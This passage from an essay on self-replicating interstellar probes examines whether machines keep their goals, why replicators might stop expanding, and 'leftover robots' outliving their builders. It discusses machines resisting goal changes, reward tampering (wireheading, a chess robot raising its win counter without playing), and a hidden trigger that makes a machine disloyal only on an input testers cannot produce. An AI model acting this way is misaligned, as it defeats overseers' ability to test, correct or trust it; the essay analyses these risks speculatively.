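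A probe alone at its star has little reason to change its goal in response to promises or threats, but it might do so to save memory. It might delete its instructions for looking after visitors, for example, if it concludes that none will ever come. Omohundro thinks this is unlikely in practice. That seems right for a machine with plentiful memory, but less so for one that stores each bit in a ferrite ring.

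The argument also applies to a badly written goal. Omohundro imagines a chess robot with an internal counter of games won. If its goal is to maximize the counter, it can raise the number without playing. The robot would then have no reason to play chess, but it would still have reason to keep its goal. He thinks builders can avoid this by stating the goal in terms of what should happen in the world.

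Bostrom considers that, for a machine that can copy itself, keeping its goal is even more fundamental than survival. A probe could accept its own destruction if its copies would continue to pursue the goal. People tend to put survival first because it is usually one of their final goals.

People also let their goals change. Someone with no particular interest in children may decide to have a child, expecting to come to love it for its own sake. Bostrom suggests several explanations, including that people don't know exactly what their goals are and that some want to become a certain kind of person. A machine with a humanlike mind might therefore do little to keep its goal from changing, even if it could plan very well.

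### Would a clever machine notice that its goal is pointless?

A machine might protect its goal from mutation and sabotage but eventually decide for itself that counting sand isn't worth doing. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. If this is right, great intelligence need not lead the machine to abandon its goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and these skills are as useful for counting sand as for any other goal.

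David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate action supports the orthogonality thesis. If Hume was right, a machine that learned its goal was pointless would change course only if it already wanted to avoid pointless goals. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. The machine might have a standing desire strong enough to override everything else. It might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that are supposed to motivate action. Or it might work so differently from a human mind that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires.

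Bostrom also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who cares about pain on every day except future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at planning, which is all the thesis requires.

A very simple machine couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and a machine that urgently wanted to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones last. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a post on a philosophy blog, points out that Bostrom answers some objections by appealing to final goals that are already overwhelming and dynamically stable. Those answers assume stability, so they can't be used to prove it.

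The thesis removes one reason to expect an odd goal to change. Bostrom also thinks it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human values. If so, builders who got their machines' goals wrong might well leave behind machines with simple, strange goals.

### Machines without a clear goal

The argument for goal preservation assumes that the machine has a definite goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that value systems are too complex and too implicit for anyone to write down as a utility function. Living things tell good from bad by many separate mechanisms, which evolved at different times and respond to different situations, and no single function combines them all.

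*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) raises a related worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Humans seem to hold their values as a mixture of rules of thumb, intuitions and habits of thought. If AGI does the same, learning something new could occasionally shift its values, even if no bit in its memory had been corrupted.

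Omohundro expects a self-improving machine to work out what its goals are and state them explicitly for its future versions. But writing down a vague goal can change it. Suppose a machine that runs a theme park has always kept the rides running and the visitors safe, and has never had to choose between the two. Once it writes down which matters more, it has a goal that it didn't have before. Two probes that began with the same unranked goals could write down opposite rankings, and each would then protect its own ranking from change.

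This objection is weaker against a machine whose builders gave it one explicit goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* is about organisms and about language models, which learn values from human texts and feedback. It also argues that AI doesn't value survival because it lacks the drive of an organism that must take in resources to sustain itself. That may be true of a chatbot, but a probe must also take in energy and material to keep running, so it differs less clearly from an organism.

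### Successors the machine can't check

Spreading copies over a wide area protects a goal against accidents. Even so, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) predicts that each copy will want to preserve itself, because it will be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. A probe has little reason to doubt that an exact copy shares its goal, but if it gives its offspring a better mind, it may be unable to prove that the new mind does.

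Suppose that every redesign has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a machine with a different goal. A probe that doubled its efficiency through a single redesign would probably have made a good bet. But if every generation redesigned the next, the chance that the goal would survive 10,000 generations would be

0.999^10,000 ≈ 1 in 22,000.

To have a 90 per cent chance of keeping its goal, a machine would need the risk of changing it in each redesign to be below about one in 95,000. A machine that cares about the distant future therefore has a strong reason to redesign itself rarely and otherwise make exact copies. By doing this it would give up improvements and might lose stars to less cautious rivals.

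Testing would reduce the risk but not remove it. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a machine could behave well in every test and badly only on an input that its testers can't produce. For example, it could turn disloyal only when it saw the factors of a particular large number, which would be very hard for testers to find but easy for the machine to check. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the machine whenever such an input appears, or reading its intentions directly from its internal computations. They think it more likely than not that a patient institution could eventually build machines transparent enough for this.

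### When a better theory abolishes the goal

A machine can also lose track of its goal by learning more about the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that understands only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, a goal that depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum theory, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, its new model of the world may not include atoms at all. The text of the goal is unchanged, but the agent can no longer tell which states of the world satisfy it.

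de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the agent's model of what the world contains. One way to avoid it is to define the goal entirely in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which don't depend on any theory. He finds this unsatisfactory because builders care about the world, and the agent might manipulate the readings instead. That is the weakness of the chess robot's counter again.

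His alternative is to translate the goal. Let φ(t | s) be the probability that state s in the new model corresponds to state t in the old one. The value of the new state is then

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t).

To find φ, a program looks for translations in both directions between the two models. It seeks the translations that let each model most accurately predict the results of actions in the other and the resulting sensor readings.

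de Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The program matched the ends with the ends, and split the new middle location about equally between the two old inner ones. The agent therefore still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

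The ends are easy to translate because the agent can recognize them. If it had wanted to stand in the third of the four locations, the same translation would send it to the fourth of the five and value the middle one about half as much. That would be the wrong place if the intended goal was to stand two steps from the left-hand end, which is the middle location. De Blanc's program also found several different solutions from random starting points, and he reported the best of ten runs. Two identical probes that searched this way might settle on different translations of the same goal.

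He presents the method as ad hoc. It works only for a certain class of models and would take far too much computation for large ones. A machine built to keep an amusement park open doesn't need a general solution, though, since it can still recognize a roller coaster after it learns quantum theory. Goals that rest on their builders' mistakes are much more vulnerable to changes in the machine's model. A machine whose goal was to guard its builders' immortal souls might find nothing in its best model of the world that fits that description. Raiden suggests that an AI unable to resolve such a crisis might fail, whereas a machine that never revises its model never has one.

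### Machines that restore one another

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Error-correcting codes and scattered backups would preserve the description of the values. The institution could also store whole minds, either copies of human minds or AIs that had learned what its founders meant. These minds could answer questions about new moral problems, which the people who wrote the Bible can no longer do.

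Correct storage does not prevent changes that come from correct processing, because machines that act in the world have to learn. Finnveden and colleagues therefore describe ways for an institution to stay on course even if its individual members drift:

- It can regularly return machines to an earlier state that has passed its tests.
- It can start up a fresh copy of the original mind to judge a difficult case, giving it only the facts it needs.
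- Machines that have learned little can supervise those that have learned a lot.
- Many copies with slightly different backgrounds can vote, which removes random drift.
- It can refuse to consider any argument that keeps changing its members' minds, or even halt philosophy and technology altogether.

Refusing to think about some questions could preserve even incoherent values. Finnveden and colleagues also allow that institutions that pursue philosophy might all end up behaving similarly, for instance if objective moral truths exist. In that case, only institutions that avoided some philosophical questions could keep an odd goal.

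They think lasting stability would require AGI that reliably shares a chosen goal, which nobody yet knows how to build. It would also require an institution powerful enough to defend itself, which on Earth would take the agreement of most of the world's economic and military powers. They regard the arguments about storage and defence as solid. They are less certain that the machines would stay loyal, since they know of no convincing objection but can't rule out every source of drift. Leaving aside meetings with aliens, they think a society stable for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, but they don't claim that anyone is likely to build one.

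This improved considerably on earlier arguments. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky had called his own discussion of societies that stay stable for billions of years "pretty hand-wavy". Even so, the case for machines that keep their goals is still a list of plausible safeguards that nobody has tried over long periods.

The philosopher William MacAskill builds on it in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a world power that gives an AGI the job of enforcing a constitution. As the AGI enforcers learn and change, the power reloads the original AGI to check them, as though Americans could ask Madison and Hamilton how to interpret theirs. He also describes self-protecting preferences. For example, someone able to edit their own mind might choose to obey a religious teacher and to want to keep obeying.

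MacAskill adds that lock-in need not be complete from the start. A government that could hold power for ten years might use them to secure another 20, then use those to secure 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each step had a 1 per cent chance of failing, the government would have a 76 per cent chance of surviving the 27 steps needed to pass a billion years. If the risk instead stayed at 1 per cent per decade, the government would have only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The scheme therefore depends on rulers who keep finding better safeguards, which leftover robots with a fixed program could not do.

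*Here Are The Pathways*, a later post about the dangers of lock-in, suggests that MacAskill's "persistent path dependence" may be a more precise term, but still uses "lock-in" for features of the world that last for centuries, millennia or longer. A probe's goal would have to last for the longer end of that range, because a probe of Freitas's design would take more than a thousand years to make one hop between stars.

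Distance makes mutual correction harder for probes than for an institution on one planet. Finnveden and colleagues would prefer a central authority to interpret a complicated goal, because separate interpreters might diverge and come into conflict. But a probe that sent a question across the Galaxy would wait 200,000 years for an answer. Neighbours 10 light-years apart could exchange a question and answer every 20 years, or 50 times during one of REPRO's thousand-year stops. Each star would therefore need its own copy of the central authority, with neighbours as a second check.

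The checks could also do harm. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that a supervisor that receives only a short summary may mistake a sensible decision for a betrayal. It might then keep undoing changes that the probe needs in order to survive. Detecting a rogue neighbour also doesn't stop it. A machine with a new goal has the same reason to protect that goal as its neighbours have to restore the old one, so the neighbours would need to be able to overpower it from 10 light-years away.

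### Goals whose object has vanished

Even if the safeguards work and a probe still has an exact copy of its goal long after its builders have died out, it has to apply a goal worded for their world to a different one. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that the difference between drift and a proper response to new facts in such a case depends on the goal.

Take "serve the builders". Let p be the probability that some builders are still alive, and V(a) how well an action a would serve them if they were. If they are all dead, nothing the machine does can serve them, so every action has the same value c. The expected value of an action is then

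EU(a) = p × V(a) + (1 − p) × c.

The best action is the same whether p is 99 per cent or one in a billion. A machine with no other goal would go on searching for its builders and keeping their rooms ready as long as it thought there was any chance. If p were exactly zero, every action would be equally good, and the machine might do anything or nothing. If it had a second goal, such as keeping the rides polished, the best action would depend on p, because searching would take time away from polishing.

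The formula also assumes that the machine can't make new builders. If it had their genetic code, it might grow some. If its definition of a builder were loose, it might manufacture creatures that met the definition and were easier to please. If the builders had stored copies of their minds, the machine could consult those. A machine with a fixed program would do none of this. With no guests left, it would keep serving dinner if it ran on a schedule, but not if it needed a guest to ring first.

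A machine with the goal "report home" can keep transmitting when nobody is left to receive its reports. A simple program could do this, but it would need to keep track of where home was. A star that moves at 30 kilometres a second relative to the probe shifts by a light-year every 10,000 years, so a machine that always aimed at the same point in the sky could miss its builders even if they were still alive. A planner whose goal was for home to know its findings would behave like the servant above and transmit if there was even the smallest chance of a listener. If its goal was to collect acknowledgements, it might build a transmitter and acknowledge its own reports.

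The goal "wait for orders" survives the loss of the builders best, because silence is normal for a waiting machine and, without a time limit, never gives it a reason to stop. The machine also needs a test for what counts as an order. A strict test, such as a secret code, would leave it waiting forever once the last person who knew the code had died, but with a loose test it might obey a stranger or mistake a burst of noise for an order.

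A probe can also build while it waits. MacAskill describes probes that arrive at a star, build up an industrial base and construct an array of radio telescopes to receive further instructions. A planner whose goal was to be sure of hearing a faint order could always add another telescope. A simple machine would listen with the antenna it had, but it would wear out unless its program also told it to repair that antenna and, eventually, to build a replacement for itself.

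## Why replicators might stop expanding

A machine that waits at one star for orders and repairs its own antenna has stopped expanding, but it still works and has kept its goal. Writers on the Fermi paradox have proposed several other reasons why machines or colonists might stop. Most of these writers wanted to explain why nobody has found any aliens, which is harder than explaining why some machines might stop expanding.

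### One exception is enough

David Brin, a physicist and novelist, coined the term "principle of non-exclusiveness" for the idea that alien species will not all behave in the same way. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) explains that if even one civilization had sent out probes, they should have reached every star by now. Anyone who explains the silence by saying that probes stop expanding must therefore show that every line of probes stops, whoever launched it.

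If each line of probes has a 99 per cent chance of stopping early, whatever the others do, the chance that all of them stop is 90 per cent for ten lines, 37 per cent for 100 and about one in 23,000 for 1,000. Wiley assumes that at least 100,000 societies have arisen in the Galaxy, counting colonies separately, and that at least a tenth of them send out probes. That makes at least 10,000 lines. For an even chance that all 10,000 stop, each would need a 99.993 per cent chance of stopping.

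Separate lines of probes could all stop expanding for the same reason. If no asteroid contains some essential material in a usable form, every line will fail, however many civilizations try. A limit that builders choose is a much weaker explanation for why replicators stop, because the next civilization can choose differently.

Ashworth (2022), in *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered*, disputes recent claims that probes must fail after a certain number of generations. After considering growth rates, propulsion and the motives of builders and machines, he concludes that probes may spread freely through the Galaxy if they start in favourable conditions. But he thinks their absence from the Solar System is only a weak constraint, which still allows for one or a very few civilizations that launch them. For example, probes that need 11 million years to cross the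 Galaxy might not have arrived yet if they set out five million years ago. A recent launch can't explain the absence of probes from many civilizations, though, since 11 million years is only about 0.1 per cent of the Galaxy's age.

A mechanism can describe what most replicators do even if it fails to explain why we see no sign of alien activity. If nine in ten lineages of probes stopped expanding and stayed quiet, leftover robots would be the usual outcome, at least until the lineages that kept expanding reached them.

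### Counting generations

Human cells in culture divide about 50 times and then stop, a ceiling called the Hayflick limit. The caps on the ends of their chromosomes, called telomeres, shorten at each division until they are too short for the cell to divide again. Ellery proposes a similar counter for self-replicating machines. The memory that holds a machine's blueprint has a tail of blank memory cells. To reproduce, the machine physically removes one cell from its own tail, builds its offspring a memory with a tail of the new length, and then copies the blueprint across. When the tail runs out, copying stops. In Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, Ellery says that builders would set the tail's length to match the number of generations they needed.

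If every machine makes r offspring per generation and keeps working itself, i generations produce

P = (1 + r)^i

machines. With two offspring each, 13 generations give about 1.6 million, close to the 1.5 million in Ellery's example. He suggests 24 generations for colonizing the Galaxy, for which the formula gives 282 billion machines, although his paper states 424 billion.

A tail that loses one cell per hop cannot both prevent crowding near home and let probes cross the Galaxy star by star. At one probe per 10-light-year cube, there is room for only about 58,000 probes within 24 hops of 10 light-years. Crossing the Galaxy in such hops would take a tail of about 10,000 cells, which is far too long to stop a population explosion near home. A short tail would confine a probe's descendants to a small region, though probes that flew directly to distant stars could get much farther on the same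 tail.

The limit is also vulnerable to copying errors. Error-correcting codes protect information that should stay the same, but the tail has to change with each copy. A repair system that replaced missing memory cells would defeat the counter. The enzyme telomerase rebuilds the caps on chromosomes, and Ellery reports that it is active in 85 to 90 per cent of human tumours. He also sees a weakness in letting each machine make two offspring with equal tails, because this requires another counter to stop it making a third. If that counter fails, the machine can go on reproducing.

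Suppose one copy in a million has an error that breaks the limit and is inherited by its descendants. A bubble of 58,000 probes would then have about a 6 per cent chance of producing a line of probes without the limit. A population of 282 billion would produce roughly 280,000 such lines. Selection would strongly favour these lines, since all the other machines would have stopped.

Ellery's last safeguard is a computer virus, stored in each machine's memory, that would activate if the machine tried to build a third offspring. The virus would alter the machine's neural networks so that they could only output their own settings, leaving the machine unable to reproduce. Ellery considered cutting the networks' connections instead, but worried that metal whiskers might grow across the gaps. Unlike the tail, the virus is ordinary data, so error-correcting codes can protect it, though it would still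 need a working trigger.

Builders could also limit probes to one per star. Each probe would check for an existing factory before building its own, and a factory would turn to other work once it had sent offspring to the neighbouring stars that had none. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* similarly suggests that healthy replicators might switch to other work once there are enough of them. This rule limits the number of machines at each star, but expansion continues until the probes run out of stars. The limit also applies only within each mission, so a star reached by several missions could hold several probes. Wiley multiplies his estimates of how many societies launch probes, how many missions each undertakes and how much of the Galaxy each mission reaches. His lowest figures give 100 probes in the Solar System, and his highest give 100 billion.

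A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *Why Fill a Galaxy with Self-Reproducing Probes?* (2022) suggested a stricter plan, in which machines would multiply only in the home system and the probes they sent out couldn't reproduce. At a fifth of the speed of light, such probes could visit the whole Galaxy within a million years. Copying errors couldn't build up along the way because the probes wouldn't copy themselves.

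The home system probably has enough material to build a hundred billion ships that don't replicate. Even if each were as heavy as Freitas's REPRO, together they would weigh about a seventieth as much as the Moon, mostly in fuel, and ships without a factory on board could be far lighter. This would be a safe way to explore, but some ships would have to work after flights of hundreds of thousands of years. Nothing would replace them when they wore out, so they wouldn't become a lasting population of robots.

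### How much a goal consumes

A machine may also stop expanding because it has met its goal. A goal is satiable if a limited amount of matter and energy can fully meet it. Whether a goal is satiable has little to do with how odd it is. Calculating digits of pi for nobody is an odd goal, but it is not satiable, because there is always another digit and more matter and energy help to find it sooner. Counting the grains of sand on one beach is just as odd, but a machine can finish it with limited resources.

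Greg Matloff, a physicist, has listed reasons why a civilization might launch von Neumann probes, and his list shows the same variety. Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes?* reports that it includes messages from a dying civilization, hidden observers and capsules of simple life for sterile oceans. Centauri Dreams adds his suggestion that probes might build structures large enough to alter the course of cosmic evolution. Some of these jobs need a single factory, while others could use up galaxies:

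| Goal | Needs at each star | Stars needed | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute digits of pi | Everything available | All | Never |
| Fill space with smiles | Everything available | All | When the matter runs out |
| Guard one planetary system | Depends on the expected enemy | One, perhaps with outposts | Never |
| Run one park | A power station and a repair shop | One | Never, but the needs stay modest |
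| Plant microbes on sterile worlds | One factory | All with suitable worlds | After the last world |
| Map every star once | A telescope and a transmitter | All | After the last star |
| Leave a monument | A quarry | One | When the monument is finished |

A Dyson sphere would be very useful to the machines in the first two rows. The mapping machine would spread just as widely but would have no use for most of each star's light.

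The park needs little energy. If it used a gigawatt for ten billion years, it would consume 3.2 × 10²⁶ joules, less than the Sun gives off in one second. Keeping the park open until the star dies is a goal that can be satisfied. But if the machine has to keep it open for as long as physics allows, it has a reason to store fuel for the time after the star dies, and it may never have enough.

A capable planner might keep expanding even with a goal that can be fully achieved, because it could never be quite certain that it had succeeded. A probe mapping the stars, for example, might have missed a faint one. If its only goal is to complete the map, it would use any amount of matter to reduce that doubt even slightly. A probe waiting for orders might keep adding telescopes for the same reason.

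Builders could prevent this by making the machine care slightly about how much it uses. Suppose it values a completed map at 1 and each tonne of matter at a small cost c, and its remaining doubt after using M tonnes is 1/M. It then chooses the M that maximizes

1 − 1/M − cM,

which is M = 1/√c. If c is a trillionth, the machine stops at a million tonnes, an asteroid less than 100 metres across. If c is zero, it never stops. In this example, even an absurdly small cost, about 10⁻⁴¹ per tonne, would keep it from using up a planet the size of Mercury. Real doubts may not shrink so neatly, but a builder who thought of the problem could probably solve it. A simple machine wouldn't have it at all, since its program would tell it to stop when the last star was on the list.

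If a replicator has a satiable goal, meaning one it can finish, the limit on its expansion would depend on a small part of its blueprint. If the blueprint stored the number of parks to build as an unsigned 32-bit integer, flipping the highest bit would change 1 to 2,147,483,649. Error-correcting codes could make such errors extremely rare. A bigger problem with using satiable goals to explain why we see no signs of alien civilizations is that such goals are a matter of choice or luck. Even if every other civilization built replicators that stop, one could leave behind a machine that keeps expanding to compute more digits of pi.

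### Losing probes faster than they multiply

Probes could also keep trying to expand and fail. If each one launches m copies, and a share s of them survive the flight and build working factories, the average number of successors is

R = m × s.

Suppose each probe launches two copies, and each copy has a 45 per cent chance of succeeding. R, the average number of successful copies per probe, is then 0.9, and a founding fleet of 1,000 would shrink to an average of less than one probe after 66 generations, or 660 light-years if each generation travels 10. If the success rate is 60 per cent, R is 1.2 and the line can grow, but a line founded by one probe still has a 44 per cent chance of dying out. With ten founders, the risk falls to about 0.03 per cent.

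Replicators could easily escape this limit by launching more probes. A third launch per factory would raise R from 0.9 to 1.35. A factory that survived for 5,000 years and launched a probe every 500 years would need only a little over one in ten to succeed. A copying error that made factories launch more often could therefore make a shrinking line grow. Losses would stop every civilization only if the flight itself were so dangerous that no feasible number of launches could make up for it, or if something like error catastrophe ruined the machines along the way.

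*The Fermi Paradox* (Landis, 1998) suggests that expansion may stop because some settlers lose interest. In its model, ships can fly only a limited distance, and messages take so long that each colony soon develops its own culture. Each colony has a probability P of sending out ships, and otherwise it never does. This makes settlement a problem in percolation theory, the mathematics of how water seeps through rock whose pores are partly blocked.

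The outcome depends on a critical value of P. Suppose each colony has N neighbours within range. One neighbour is the colony it came from, which leaves N − 1 new places to settle, and a share P of these will send ships in turn. Growth can continue if

P × (N − 1) > 1.

For six neighbours, this puts the critical value at 20 per cent. On a real map, colonies compete for the same stars, which raises the critical value to about 31 per cent on a cubic grid. Below the critical value, an outer shell of colonies that don't send ships eventually surrounds all the colonies that would. Above it, settlement can spread without limit but leaves pockets that nobody visits. Near the critical value, both settled and empty regions can be very large, and Earth might lie in an empty one.

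Landis set P, the probability that a colony goes on to settle others, at one third and argued for about five neighbours. Wiley used the same P with six neighbours and reproduced the shell of non-settling colonies that traps the settlers inside. He then limited each colony's lifetime to 20 time steps. When a colony in the shell died, settlers from inside could pass through the gap and fill the grid. The grid also filled when colonies had a 1 per cent chance per step of switching between settling and not settling. A permanent shell therefore needs colonies that neither die nor change. Death can also stop an expansion if colonies die before they can replace themselves.

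Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012) describes a set of simulations covering 250,000 years, in which the largest empty region inside the settled zone was roughly 30 light-years across. The modellers thought it highly unlikely that Earth lies in such a small gap, since humans have broadcast radio for about a century and listened for alien signals since 1960. This is a good argument against neighbours that would transmit or answer, but a weaker one against machines that do neither.

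Landis's explanation fits probes badly. In his model, each colony has a probability P of founding others, and colonies differ because their cultures drift apart. Faithful copies of a probe all follow the same rule, so P is either 0 or 1. A line of probes that copies itself accurately enough to keep an odd goal for a billion years will therefore not be surrounded by related probes that have stopped travelling.

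The same mathematics could apply if stars differed instead of settlers. If only one star in ten had the ores a factory needs, the rest would block the way, and no copying error would change that. A ship with twice the range might get past them, because a probe with five stars within reach would then have about 40, and the simple formula would put the critical value below 3 per cent.

### Slow growth

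Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, argue that nobody sees a galactic civilization because exponential growth can't last. Civilizations that grow slowly may not have had time to settle the Galaxy, and those that grew fast may have settled it and then collapsed. Haqq-Misra and Baum point out that human population growth is slowing and that some human societies, such as the Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, have lived with little growth. Wiley replies that the Kung San aren't the people who spread across the Earth.

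It is true that space travel can't keep up with exponential growth for long. Wiley recounts a calculation by Colin McInnes, who assumed that a population grows at a rate g and spreads out just fast enough to avoid crowding. Its volume must also grow at the rate g, so its radius grows at g/3 and its edge moves at gR/3. The edge reaches a top speed v when

R = 3v/g.

A population that grows 1 per cent a year and expands at the speed of light starts to outgrow the space it can reach when it is 300 light-years from home, after about 8,000 years. Wiley thinks a twentieth of light speed is more realistic, which reduces the limit to 15 light-years. Beyond this limit, called the "light cage", the population becomes more and more crowded until it stops growing or collapses.

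But replicators could fill the Galaxy while growing far more slowly than 1 per cent a year. Spreading from one star to 100 billion over ten billion years takes an average of one new star a year for every 400 million already occupied. McInnes himself considered a civilization that grows quickly at its edge and stops growing wherever resources run short. He found that it could fill the Galaxy in a few million years, though he doubted that it would keep expanding. Probes that built one factory per star would behave much the same way.

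*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright et al., 2014) makes a related objection to the sustainability argument. Civilizations on Earth have collapsed many times without permanently stopping human growth. A galactic society could likewise consist of many separate societies that each live within their means, but the sustainability argument treats them as one unit. To explain the silence, the argument would have to show either that no civilization ever manages to found a single colony or that stable civilizations always decline to try. Wright and colleagues say the second possibility would have nothing to do with sustainability.

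Probes that limit their expansion would keep doing so if every copy were exact, but a variant that expanded faster could claim the empty stars first. Some probes might therefore expand slowly, but that doesn't explain why all of them would have to.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, propose that alien civilizations exist but are mostly asleep. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through the hot months as others hibernate through the cold ones. Such civilizations want to compute as much as possible, and erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least

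E = kT ln 2

joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant. In the present cosmic background, at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, a joule can erase about 4 × 10²² bits. When the universe is 100 times colder, it could erase 100 times as many. A machine that wanted digits of pi might therefore save its fuel for later. A machine that ran a park would gain almost nothing by closing it for the summer.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) object to the physics in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. Erasing a bit moves disorder from the computer into something else. Waiting helps only if that disorder has to go into the cosmic background. Today's universe contains plenty of matter that is far from maximum disorder and could absorb it directly. Each bit of order used this way erases one bit in the computer, now or later, so waiting for the background to cool brings no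 gain.

Even if waiting were worthwhile, it would postpone the use of matter without preventing expansion. Sandberg and his co-authors note that early civilizations have a much better chance of colonizing space before later ones do. A civilization that aestivated at home might wake to find the rest of the Galaxy taken. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) reports criticism of both the opportunity costs and the thermodynamics of aestivation. It also discusses John Smart's idea that advanced civilizations turn inward, towards small, efficient computers. The paper argues that such a civilization could still send cheap probes, archives and seed factories to nearby stars as a precaution.

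Sleeping machines would need to copy themselves with extraordinary accuracy. The cosmic microwave background will take nearly 80 billion years to become 100 times colder. A guardian factory that rebuilt itself every 5,000 years would be copied about 16 million times in that period. If an error woke a machine early, it would have unused fuel all around it and neighbours that might be slow to react.

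### Machines that reward themselves

Some machines learn or act by trying to increase a reward signal, a number meant to measure how well they are doing. A clever enough machine might find that it can change the number directly, as Omohundro's chess robot could raise its count of games won without playing. Writers on AI call this wireheading. A probe that did this might set the signal to its maximum and then do nothing more, leaving an idle factory on a moon.

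Whether a probe that controls its own reward signal would stop expanding depends on what it values. If it cares only about the signal at this moment, it has nothing left to do once the signal reaches a fixed maximum. It wouldn't repair itself, so it would eventually wear out. If it cares about the signal in all future moments, it has reason to guard the memory that holds the number, secure a supply of power and remove anything that might interfere. It could then expand as much as any other probe. If it wants the number to be as high as possible, it would want more memory to raise the maximum, since each extra bit roughly doubles the largest number it can store.

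With two offspring per probe, the line dies out only if more than half of the probes start rewarding themselves before they reproduce. A REPRO factory launches its offspring after 1,000 years. If its computer took 2,000 years to learn to reward itself, the front would keep moving and leave idle factories behind it. Copying errors that delayed this or made the computer too simple to do it would help a line to spread. Wireheading could leave many dead or dormant machines, but a probe with a fixed program and no reward signal would not be at risk.

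### Police

Most of these limits have to arise separately in every line of probes, but with a police force, one line could impose its limits on all the others. Armstrong and Sandberg's police probes would do this on behalf of a civilization that wanted to stop its own members from expanding. Ellery, in his 2025 paper on traces of probes in the Solar System, describes a scenario that might give one civilization similar power over its rivals. Several civilizations explore quietly until they have to compete for resources, and the most advanced one becomes dominant. The first to spread has the advantage because it meets no competition.

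Ellery also applies the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace than if both attacked. Players who meet repeatedly can punish an attack later, but he concludes that strangers who meet only once do better by destroying the other side. The "berserkers" in Fred Saberhagen's fiction, machines that sterilize planets where advanced life appears, behave this way. His argument depends on each side being able to destroy the other in one move, which would be difficult if one had already spread to thousands of stars.

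A police force meant to stop replicators from expanding would need to be at every star before trouble started. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a machine with the right designs could turn Mercury into a Dyson sphere in about 31 years. If the nearest police base were 10 light-years away, news would take 10 years to reach it, and a ship as fast as the REPRO probe would take another 83 years to arrive.

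Some stations in a force that large would fail. If it had one at each of 100 billion stars, and each broke down on average once in a billion years, 100 would fail every year. If neighbours took 1,000 years to replace each one, about 100,000 stars would be unguarded at any time. That is only one star in a million, so most newcomers would still meet a working station, and a runaway that began at an unguarded star would be surrounded almost entirely by guarded ones.

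A copying error could also make the police probes replicate without limit. This would be more dangerous than the same error in an ordinary probe, because the police already have factories, weapons and access to every star. Their stations could check one another's blueprints and destroy any station whose blueprint had changed, as long as the error hadn't also altered the checks. If the checks worked, the police could keep enforcing their builders' ban on Dyson spheres for billions of years after the builders had gone.

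## Leftover robots: the argument and its weak points

Leftover robots are self-replicating machines that keep operating after the civilization that built them has died out. Police stations that went on enforcing a ban on Dyson spheres after their builders were gone would be an example. That ban has a recognizable purpose, but leftover robots might also pursue goals that make no sense to anyone still alive. Two papers on risks to humanity describe machines of this kind.

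### Alien zombies and amusement machinery

*Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* (Turchin, 2018) lists ways extraterrestrials could contribute to human extinction, including some that would still apply if they had died out long ago. Under the heading "Deadly remains and alien zombies", Turchin suggests that a civilization's AI might crash and leave semi-intelligent remnants that roam the universe with a "random and crazy goal system". Their damaged reasoning could make them pursue absurd goals single-mindedly. Later in the paper, he describes brain-damaged robots that can still copy themselves.

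Turchin says the remnants will probably evolve into a wave of von Neumann probes that colonizes space. He cites a 2010 blog post by Katja Grace for this, but elsewhere in the paper he cites the same post for the claim that a hostile AI could start its own wave of colonization. A working hostile AI could plan such a wave, but Turchin doesn't explain how a broken remnant would come to start one. Selection might lead to this, but only if the remnants copied themselves with enough errors to produce variants.

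Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) keep this prediction in a revised version with the same title. They add that weapons from an ancient space war might lie dormant like land mines, some of which nobody ever sets off.

In an appendix about possible lost civilizations on Earth, Turchin proposes that their remains become safer with age, because time destroys most dangerous technology, and are riskier if their makers were more intelligent. Self-replicating machines would be an exception to the rule about age, because a factory that rebuilds itself every 5,000 years never gets much older than that, however long ago its builders died.

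The amusement machinery comes from a later paper, *UAP and Global Catastrophic Risks*, in which Turchin asks what dangers might follow if some unidentified aerial phenomena (UAP, a newer term for UFOs) turned out to be real. He borrows the phrase "Disneyland of the Gods" from the title of a 1988 book by John Keel, but his scenario has no gods. Entertainment robots locked into their goal spread through the universe and keep building attractions that nobody visits.

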